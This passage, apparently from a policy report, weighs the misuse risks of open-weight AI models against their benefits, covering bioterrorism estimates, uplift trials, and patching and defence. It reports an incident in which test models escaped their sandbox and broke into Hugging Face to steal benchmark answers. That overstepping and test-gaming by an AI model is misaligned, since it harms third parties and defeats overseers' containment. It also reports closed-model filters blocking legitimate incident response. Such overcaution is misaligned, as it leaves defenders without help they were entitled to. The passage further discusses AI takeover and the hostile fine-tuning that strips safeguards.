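There is slightly more evidence about removals by websites. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users moved roughly 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, only about one in seven of those Civitai had hosted. Users may have posted others elsewhere or shared them privately. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban had no effect on copies people had already downloaded. Civitai had ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard, and the ban presumably took away that reward for making them.

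The ban on models of real people may well have reduced the number of new users, just as the replacements for seized attack services drew far fewer visitors, but there are no published download figures to confirm this. An attack service needs working servers, so a seizure interrupts even its most loyal customers, whereas someone who downloaded a model from Civitai in April 2025 could use it just as well in June. An operation like the 2022 takedown, which reduced attacks for six weeks, would therefore probably have less effect on people who already have the files.

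### Well-meaning users as witnesses

Well-meaning users could strengthen deterrence by reporting misuse they see. Ordinary policing also depends on such reports. Nagin describes programmes in which residents and property owners help the police identify the sources of local crime.

The chance that an offence is reported depends on how many people see it. If *n* people see it and each independently reports it with probability *r*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With 20 witnesses who each have a 5% chance of reporting, that is about 64%. With no witnesses it is zero, even if ten million decent people use the same model at home. A private forum for abuse imagery may have thousands of witnesses, but almost all of them are offenders and *r* is close to zero.

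To deter offenders, a report also has to lead to action. An offender who sees X ignore reports of non-consensual nudity learns that being reported has no consequences. The hacking forum's section for attack services was visible to everyone, and its administrator could have closed it, but did so only after US police warned of legal consequences.

A large majority of well-meaning users, such as novelists and hobbyists, makes it harder to detect an offender at the point of download, because the police could not reasonably investigate everyone who downloads an uncensored model.

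### Offenders whom deterrence does not reach

Impulsive offenders may not think about the police. A patrol can still stop them on the street because an officer is there, but no officer is there when someone privately makes a fake picture of a former girlfriend on impulse. Small obstacles probably work better on such people than the threat of punishment, unless they already have a model that makes such pictures easily.

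People who offend for money should be easier to deter because they have a reason to weigh the risks, but crime can pay well enough to be worth some risk. Smirnova and Holt (2024), in *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers*, studied 42 attack services that were running in 2019 and early 2020, after a series of arrests. They assumed that only half of the registered customers had paid, and still concluded that the potential income could persuade people to enter the business and stay in it. They had to guess which subscriptions customers chose and did not subtract costs, so the profits may have been much smaller. Making payment difficult can help. When PayPal closed accounts linked to attack services, the services' revenue fell substantially, but they switched to cryptocurrency.

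Ideological offenders may accept punishment for the sake of their cause, or welcome a trial for the publicity. Government hackers, such as those behind LAMEHUG, have little to fear from foreign police as long as they stay in their own country.

Someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to care about a prison sentence, but they may still care about failing. If they think the police will discover the plan in time, they might give up or choose a less ambitious one. Detection is therefore useful only before the attack, while they are still asking questions, testing methods and buying supplies. A company that runs a closed model could notice the questions. If the attacker asks a model running at home instead, the first person able to notice the plan may be whoever sells them the supplies.

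## Rare attacks that could kill many people

Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. If someone ever uses an open-weight model to do it, the culprit will probably be one person or a small group among millions of users, and the share of users who are malicious will still round to zero. But one successful attack could do more harm than all the fraud and hacking the model ever helps with. The risk therefore depends on how often such people try, how often they succeed and how many people die when they do.

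Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, used this shorter version of the harm formula to study terrorism. They thought AI would probably increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success, because it gives someone working alone advice that used to require accomplices. They were less sure that attacks would become deadlier, since physical obstacles remain even when the plan is good. They cautioned that they were judging only the direction of these effects, which might be small.

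### Few have tried and most have failed

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Of these, 263 succeeded, but only 26 of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents did. The study also cites an older survey, which found only 14 cases in the 20th century of terrorists who were interested in biological weapons. In eight of those cases, the terrorists acquired one.

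Acquiring a weapon is much easier than killing many people with it. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, which Righetti defined as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people.

The sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how hard such attacks are. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it tried several times to make biological weapons and failed. It turned to sarin instead, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that similar groups could achieve much more devastating results with AI. Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientists are not enough. It is weaker evidence that a group with a patient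 expert adviser would also fail, since Aum seems to have made some fairly ordinary production mistakes that an adviser might have caught.

Most terrorists also have reasons not to try such an attack. They usually want attention for a cause, and a bomb is an easier way to get it. A contagious disease may kill their own supporters, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State both steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Lone attackers may care less about this, because they have fewer people to protect, but they give up easily. Righetti estimated that the number still willing to continue roughly halves each time the work takes twice as long, so about 8% of those who put in a month would keep going for a year. A model that shortened the work could therefore raise the risk, partly because fewer people would quit.

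The records are incomplete. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Police do not publicise every plot they stop, and nobody records the plans that people abandon. More people are therefore interested than the records show, but a smaller share of them succeed, because the missing cases are mostly failures.

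### What a quiet record can rule out

Suppose that open models good enough to help with a mass-casualty attack have been available for three years, and nobody has used one that way. This record would not show that the risk is negligible. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). At one attack a year, the chance of three years without an attack is 5%, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one a year. At one attack every two years, the chance is 22%.

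In general, *T* years without an attack rule out annual rates above about 3/*T*. Fifty years without a terrorist epidemic rule out a rate above 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 years. Most of those fifty years were also years without AI. Even the three years in the example would cover several generations of models, so the record for the latest generation would be only months long.

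An average of past deaths can mislead even more, because deaths are spread so unevenly across attacks. According to figures Righetti cites, only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and a tenth in the United States killed anyone. Yet the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because much of the total comes from the rare, extreme events in its tail.

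Natural epidemics, which Righetti used as a guide to deliberate ones, are heavy-tailed too. Most of the sources Righetti compared implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from disasters that would not appear in a study of recent decades.

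Suppose a kind of attack kills 100 people in an ordinary year but has a one-in-fifty chance each year of killing a million. The true average is about 20,000 deaths a year, and no ten-year record could come close to showing it. There is an 82% chance that the record contains no disaster and shows an average of 100, about 200 times too low. If it contains one disaster, the average is about 100,000, five times too high.

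### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterwards, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the effect of publishing the weights of models that could in fact give amateurs such help with biological weapons. He put it at about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

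The 100,000 expected deaths a year are an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, but a rare pandemic could kill millions. Greenblatt thought most of the expected deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by this estimate. Open models would, in Greenblatt's view, raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

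Multiplying 30 million deaths by a 0.1% yearly chance gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Pandemics deadlier than COVID-19 could make up the difference, and Greenblatt said the harm was heavy-tailed, but did not explain how the 0.1% and 100,000 figures fit together. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, but believed that relevant experts would give a similar figure.

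Righetti's more detailed model gives lower numbers. It multiplies the number of people with enough education and money by the fractions who could make a virus in a laboratory, who could overcome the practical obstacles outside one, and who would want to do so. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the virus spreads and the likely number of deaths. In the main AI scenario, AI models produce satisfactory attack plans and help an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza.

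| | Without such AI | With such AI and no new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The uncertainty range for the last figure is about 1,000 to 305,000. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with such AI, though they had seen Righetti's numbers first. An AI that could also discover new dangerous viruses would raise Righetti's own estimate to about 52,000.

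Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates are closer than they look. Righetti left out groups of more than five people, such as Aum. The 14,000 also appears to be the median of many simulations, and the average of such a lopsided set is higher than its median. If the logarithms of the results follow a bell curve, the stated range implies an average about four times as high, or more than 50,000. That would be within a factor of two of Greenblatt's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because both depend on a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic.

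Righetti guesses that, each year, about one science graduate in 33 million would put at least a month's work into making a virus as a weapon, and that AI might double this to one in 17 million by making success look more likely. In the AI scenario, these inputs imply about one attack every twenty years, and one in five attacks would cause an epidemic. A developer could truthfully call such a population almost entirely well-meaning, but Righetti's model would still predict thousands of deaths a year.

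### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

Greenblatt then compared the deaths with the benefits, counting each death as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At that rate, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To make up for that, open weights would have to increase the world's output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model as a closed service. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits were that large.

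Greenblatt thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the deaths. The greater worry for Greenblatt was that far more capable AI systems might one day escape human control and kill much of humanity. Researchers outside the big companies can study and alter an open model freely, which may help them learn how to keep later systems safe. Open models also show the public and governments what AI can do. Greenblatt therefore thought that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against releasing these models. Campaigning would also draw them into a damaging political fight with the many people who like open models.

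Greenblatt did not campaign for release either, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. Companies should still test their models, keep their safety promises and remove virology from the training data, which Greenblatt guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

The conclusion depends on an effect that is too small to measure and whose direction is uncertain. Greenblatt put the expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release reduced those deaths by one part in 16,000, that would offset the 100,000 deaths it was expected to cause. If it increased them by the same amount, the expected harm would double. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models might increase them by helping outsiders build more powerful AI.

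One reader of the essay also questioned the benefit to research, arguing that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and would lose little if developers kept only those closed, since they mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. Greenblatt also expected to change position once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help.

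### The break-even probability

Someone who does not share Greenblatt's view of AI takeover can still use the comparison with money. Let *B* be the annual benefit of publishing the weights, *D* the number of deaths in a disaster, and *V* the value put on each life. If the release adds *p* to the annual probability of the disaster, the expected cost is *p* × *D* × *V*. This equals the benefit when:

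*p* = *B* ÷ (*D* × *V*)

If a release brings $100 billion in benefits a year, an attack would kill 30 million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the break-even probability is 0.033% a year, or one in 3,000. A release that adds more than that to the yearly probability of an attack does more harm than good. The other rows of this table each change one assumption.

| Annual benefit | Deaths in the disaster | Value per life | Break-even probability a year |
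|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 30 million | $10 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| $100 billion | 30 million | $1 million | 1 in 300 |
| $1 trillion | 30 million | $10 million | 1 in 300 |
| $10 billion | 30 million | $10 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| $100 billion | 2.5 million | $10 million | 1 in 250 |
| $100 billion | 300 million | $10 million | 1 in 30,000 |

Greenblatt's implied figure of 0.33% is ten times the break-even probability in the first row and about equal to the break-even probabilities in the second and third. So reasonable people could accept that estimate and still disagree about release.

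Both sides can easily put the wrong numbers into this formula. The benefit and the probability should each include only what the release adds, so a novelist who would have been just as happy with a closed chatbot contributes nothing to *B*.

The formula also shows how small a share of malicious users would be enough to reach break-even. Suppose a model has ten million users, and each attempt to cause a pandemic with it has a 1% chance of success. The break-even probability in the first row then corresponds to one attempt every 30 years, or one user in 300 million each year. No survey could detect attackers that rare.

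Being fairly sure that a model is harmless may not be enough, either. Someone might be 95% confident that a release adds no risk, but think there is a 5% chance that it adds a 1% risk each year. The expected added risk is then 0.05% a year, which is above the break-even probability in the first row.

Critics could use this reasoning to object to almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If the disaster kills all eight billion people, the break-even probability falls to one in 800,000. Righetti noted that it is hard to tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-10,000 risk without long records. People can use the formula to calculate the break-even probability, but they need other evidence to judge whether the actual risk of a release exceeds it.

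### How much models help beginners

Greenblatt's estimate applies only to models that significantly help amateurs, so it matters whether any do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on safe tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

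Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

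This is encouraging, but nine successes are too few to prove much. The confidence interval for the main result is consistent with people with AI succeeding up to 2.6 times as often as the others. That would have been a success rate of about 17%, ten percentage points above the other group, which is the increase that Righetti, who also worked on the trial, had assumed in the scenario with 14,000 expected deaths. The trial gives no sign that the models of 2025 were that helpful, but it does not rule it out. But a real attacker would find the work harder than the participants did, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide anything.

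AI models help people much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who used models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher when they worked alone, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of the participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. The study had only 57 participants, and answering questions is very different from growing a virus.

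The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain in the laboratory and can't easily learn from text. Staff of SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks, think others rely on this explanation too much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In November, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation published a new analysis of what the models had told participants in the 2025 trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave wrong advice, and that newer ones are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date. Only another laboratory trial could show whether beginners do better with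 good advice.

People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they could benefit more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists, possibly with no bad intentions, used Claude for biological research that worried Anthropic. Anthropic could block the conversations only because Claude is a closed model.

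According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Developers of open models have to judge their models without those safeguards. The AI company Reflection tried to do this for its model Beam by testing whether beginners could write a better plan for making a dangerous virus with Beam than with Kimi K3, an open model already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce statistically significant results. Even if the plans had been equally good, both models could be dangerous.

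### Whether small disasters would come first

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepted that open models would probably help terrorists eventually, but thought it was a mistake to fight the models before that happened. He argued that people hate preparing for a disaster and then overreact as soon as a small one happens, so campaigners should save their energy for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

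Alexander expected bioterrorism to come with a warning, because AI would make it twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. A campaign of poisoned letters might kill two people instead of one, for example. At that point, Alexander predicted, "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything". Alexander expected the same response if hackers caused a few billion dollars of damage, and admitted that waiting for either sounded callous.

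In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its main uses. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense predicts that a major AI-enabled attack could bring unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, including restrictions on distributing models.

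Alexander also gave the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Righetti counted 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt is about a third in any one year and a little over half in any two years. The attacker would also have to use AI, and investigators would have to discover that. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. But the theft of 600,000 card numbers with the help of open models has not led to a ban so far.

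Contagious diseases are a harder case than poisoned letters. Two letters might kill twice as many people as one, but a virus either dies out after a few infections or spreads. Righetti estimates that four in five releases would fail to become an epidemic, which gives Alexander some support because the first release would probably fail. But that failure would be a useful warning only if someone recognised a handful of odd infections as an attack. A small attack might also encourage others. Greenblatt worried that well-publicised early incidents could make bioterrorism fashionable, as mass shootings inspire more mass shootings.

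The greatest difficulty for Alexander's argument is that governments cannot take back released weights. Suppose one developer releases a slightly dangerous model in January and another releases a very dangerous one in June. Someone uses the January model to kill two people in September, and governments ban open models in October. The ban prevents later releases, but the June model is already on thousands of private computers. Waiting for a small disaster works only if it happens before the release of a model that could cause a large disaster. Governments could safely wait longer if the models were closed.

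In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues examined which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. They ended with two imagined scenarios and nine predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. They worded the predictions so that events could prove them wrong. That is an advantage over Greenblatt's estimate, since even a century without a pandemic would not refute an annual probability of 0.33%. But nobody can check the predictions until the first major attack has already happened.

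## Whether well-meaning users can protect everyone else

Well-meaning users could make misuse less harmful mainly by building defences, which would work even against people no punishment would deter. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example for supporters of open models. A free Chinese model helped the company during the attack when leading closed models would not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

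According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent working without human direction used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then stole login credentials and spent a weekend moving through the internal network. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, connected several weak signals and triggered an alert.

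Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Staff therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own computers. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected, and the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

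Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to steal them.

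Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when OpenAI contacted it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reported for the training organisation SANS that the attack lasted about four days. Hugging Face said it had lost no user data, but it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because staff could not distinguish stray code from the test from real hidden malware.

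### What Hugging Face needed

The incident is good evidence that defenders may need models that don't refuse this kind of work. People responding to a break-in have to handle malicious code, and they may not have time to apply for an exemption. Lee advised companies to test a capable open model before they need one, because "an exception process is not a fallback". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought the restrictions on closed models might be making people less safe, since Chinese open models appeared to have no such restrictions.

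But a company that meant no harm caused the attack by weakening its models' safeguards for a test and then failing to contain the models. The attacker was not a malicious user, so the incident is not evidence about how many malicious users an open model attracts or how much harm they do.

It also doesn't prove that only an open model could have helped. OpenAI had been offering vetted defenders less restricted access since February, and it admitted Hugging Face to that programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to use a closed model for the analysis, although it would have had to send the log to an outsider. Some of Lee's other advice needs no language model, such as planting fake credentials and decoy systems, which AI agents struggle to tell from real ones.

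Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face depends on people sharing open models, so his position is unsurprising, but the blocked requests were a real problem even if the company benefits from pointing them out.

GLM-5.2 also helped the operator who attacked hundreds of online retailers from July onwards. Hugging Face used the same model to investigate a break-in and protect itself, but this did not help the retailers.

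### When a defence spreads

A few defenders can protect everyone else only if one fix works for many people, it reaches them before attackers do, and someone is responsible for deploying it. How well a type of harm meets these conditions largely determines its offence-defence balance, meaning whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

| Harm | Can one defence protect many people? | How quickly can it reach them? | Who has to deploy it? |
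|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | Yes, a filter covers all of a provider's customers | Often within days | Email providers |
| Attacks on software flaws | Yes, a patch works on every copy of the program | Days to months | The program's developers, then everyone who runs it |
| A deliberate pandemic | Yes, if a vaccine works | Months to years | Manufacturers, governments and health services |
| Sexual deepfakes | Rarely, because each image is new | Usually only after someone shares the image | Websites, but nobody for private images |

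Email is the most favourable case because a provider can update one filter for all its customers, who don't have to do anything. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, reports that only 6% began with email phishing. Kutscher credited better automated controls. But criminals had moved to the telephone, where no company filters calls as thoroughly as email providers filter messages. This shift to voice phishing, which accounted for 11% of the break-ins, undid some of the benefit.

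### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Software should also favour defenders, because one programmer can repair a flaw for billions of people. AI has made it much easier to find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

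Repairs were much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than a thousand such projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Most of these reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. By contrast, companies using a different Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said much of this difference arose because the companies were fixing software they controlled.

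The gap seems to have widened since. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records in early November, of which only 217 were labeled "fixed" (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The count of 217 is almost certainly lower than the real number of repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed that one set of Anthropic's records showed 202 fixes while the company's dashboard showed 421. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that the records also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

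Even with those corrections, finding a flaw is now far easier than getting it repaired. In the September records, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

A patch also does nothing until people install it. Verizon's annual study of breaches examined more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years.

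Attackers act before the 43 days are up. Kutscher reported that, on average, the first attack on a flaw came about seven days before its patch was released. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months could pull that average down, and the figure covers 2025, before the strongest current models were released. Still, faster patching can't protect the first victims of attacks that begin before a patch exists. Protecting them requires someone to find the flaw before attackers do.

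Publishing a patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI used patches this way when it had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. A company also has to fix every critical flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If it has ten critical flaws and a 90% chance of fixing each one in time, its chance of fixing all ten in time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifteen flaws, the chance falls to about 21%.

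The long-term prospects are better, because programmers can use the same models to catch flaws before they release a program. Anthropic expects important software to become much safer eventually, but it worries about the period before then, when AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. An open model released during that period helps attackers find flaws that defenders may take years to fix.

### Viruses and photographs

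A new virus could be much harder to defend against than a software flaw. In the July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei warned that a defence would take years, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

AI could help design a vaccine, but design may not be the slow part. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. In the meantime, the company had to test it on thousands of people and prepare to manufacture it. Health workers then had to inject people one at a time. Even millions of well-meaning users with an excellent biology model would not shorten most of these steps by much.

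Governments can prepare some defences in advance, such as stockpiles of masks and rules that make DNA suppliers check their orders. These measures depend mainly on money and political will, and would be worth having whether or not anyone published a model. The pre-release testing that Amodei wanted can measure how much a model helps somebody plan a weapon, but it can't easily measure how fast a country would vaccinate its population, so it would only partly answer whether biology favours attackers.

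Well-meaning users can do very little to prevent sexual deepfakes. The maker needs only a photograph and a suitable model, and the photograph has no flaw that a volunteer could repair. Websites can block copies of a known image, but a model produces a new image every time. Software that detects fakes may help a schoolgirl prove that a picture isn't real, but by then her classmates have seen it. The people best placed to prevent the harm are those who decide what goes into an image model and those who host altered versions of it.

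### Most well-meaning users are not defenders

The number of well-meaning users is a poor measure of how much defence they provide, because most of them seem to use open models for other things. If one in a thousand of a model's ten million users worked on defence, there would be ten thousand defenders. Another ten million people using the model to write stories would not increase that number. New users could still help indirectly if some of them improved the tools that defenders use.

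Project Glasswing achieved its results with a closed model and about 50 partners, who had the skill to use the model and, in many cases, the authority to repair the software. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so thousands of enthusiasts looking for flaws would not necessarily produce more repairs.

More reports could even lead to fewer fixes. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check 20 reports a month, and half of the reports they receive are genuine, so they fix ten flaws. Then many new people start sending reports using AI models, and the share of all reports that are genuine falls to one in ten. If the volunteers can't tell beforehand which reports are genuine, they still check 20 but fix only two flaws.

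Something like this is already happening. Anthropic noted that maintainers were receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced some reporting programmes to close, including one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Most people who send poor reports presumably mean well. Professionals can waste maintainers' time too. VulnCheck reported that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

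More careful help is possible. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Such work requires experts and patience, and a company can provide both without giving the model to everyone.

### Safety research on open models

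Some well-meaning users may protect others by studying the models. Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internal calculations and to test whether its safeguards still work after someone alters it. Casper and colleagues noted that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it is hard to overstate how much open weights benefit safety research.

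Safety research on released models is a better argument for release than the number of users, because a useful result can spread easily to every developer. A few dozen research groups may therefore do more for safety than millions of other users. But their results mostly improve later models, not the copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers can also invite researchers to study a closed model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. One of those models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders could study it only with the company's permission. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company chooses the researchers and what they may see, whereas anyone can investigate an open model without asking.

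### Trusted access to closed models

Companies can also give defenders a model without giving it to everyone. OpenAI started such a scheme with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals who pass the company's checks. The malicious share of users matters much less under such a scheme, because the company checks each applicant and can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

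Trusted access can also benefit people who never apply for it. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) described an expanded programme to build the company's models into security firms' products. A small business might then benefit through the security software it already buys. A defence is more likely to spread this way than through published weights, because the security firm is responsible for deploying it and has customers who expect the firm to do so.

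The main drawback is that two or three companies decide who counts as a defender and profit when defenders depend on them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, but a hospital with no security team is unlikely to lobby for it, and Anthropic acknowledged that its public model might block some legitimate security work.

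Access can also come with conditions that some defenders can't accept. Anthropic required members of its verification programme to let it retain their data, which would have been awkward for Hugging Face, whose log was full of stolen credentials. A supplier can also cut off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, whereas a defender who has tested an open model can keep using it.

Like AISI, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, treats the time before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available as a chance for defenders to prepare. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch could use this head start, but only if someone finds the flaw, checks it and writes the patch in the first few months. On this view, trusted access and open release are compatible as long as defenders get the capability first.

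### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who wants to publish weights can instead try to make the model less useful to attackers by filtering its training data. In the talk, Casper said the best defences added after the main training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and a training run normally consists of many thousands. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University removed material about biological hazards before training. Casper, who worked on the study, said this resists tampering ten times better, the same figure Bengio and colleagues gave.

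An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. A well-funded team might manage that, but the extra work should stop many people who would otherwise download an "uncensored" version, unless somebody publishes one with the knowledge put back.

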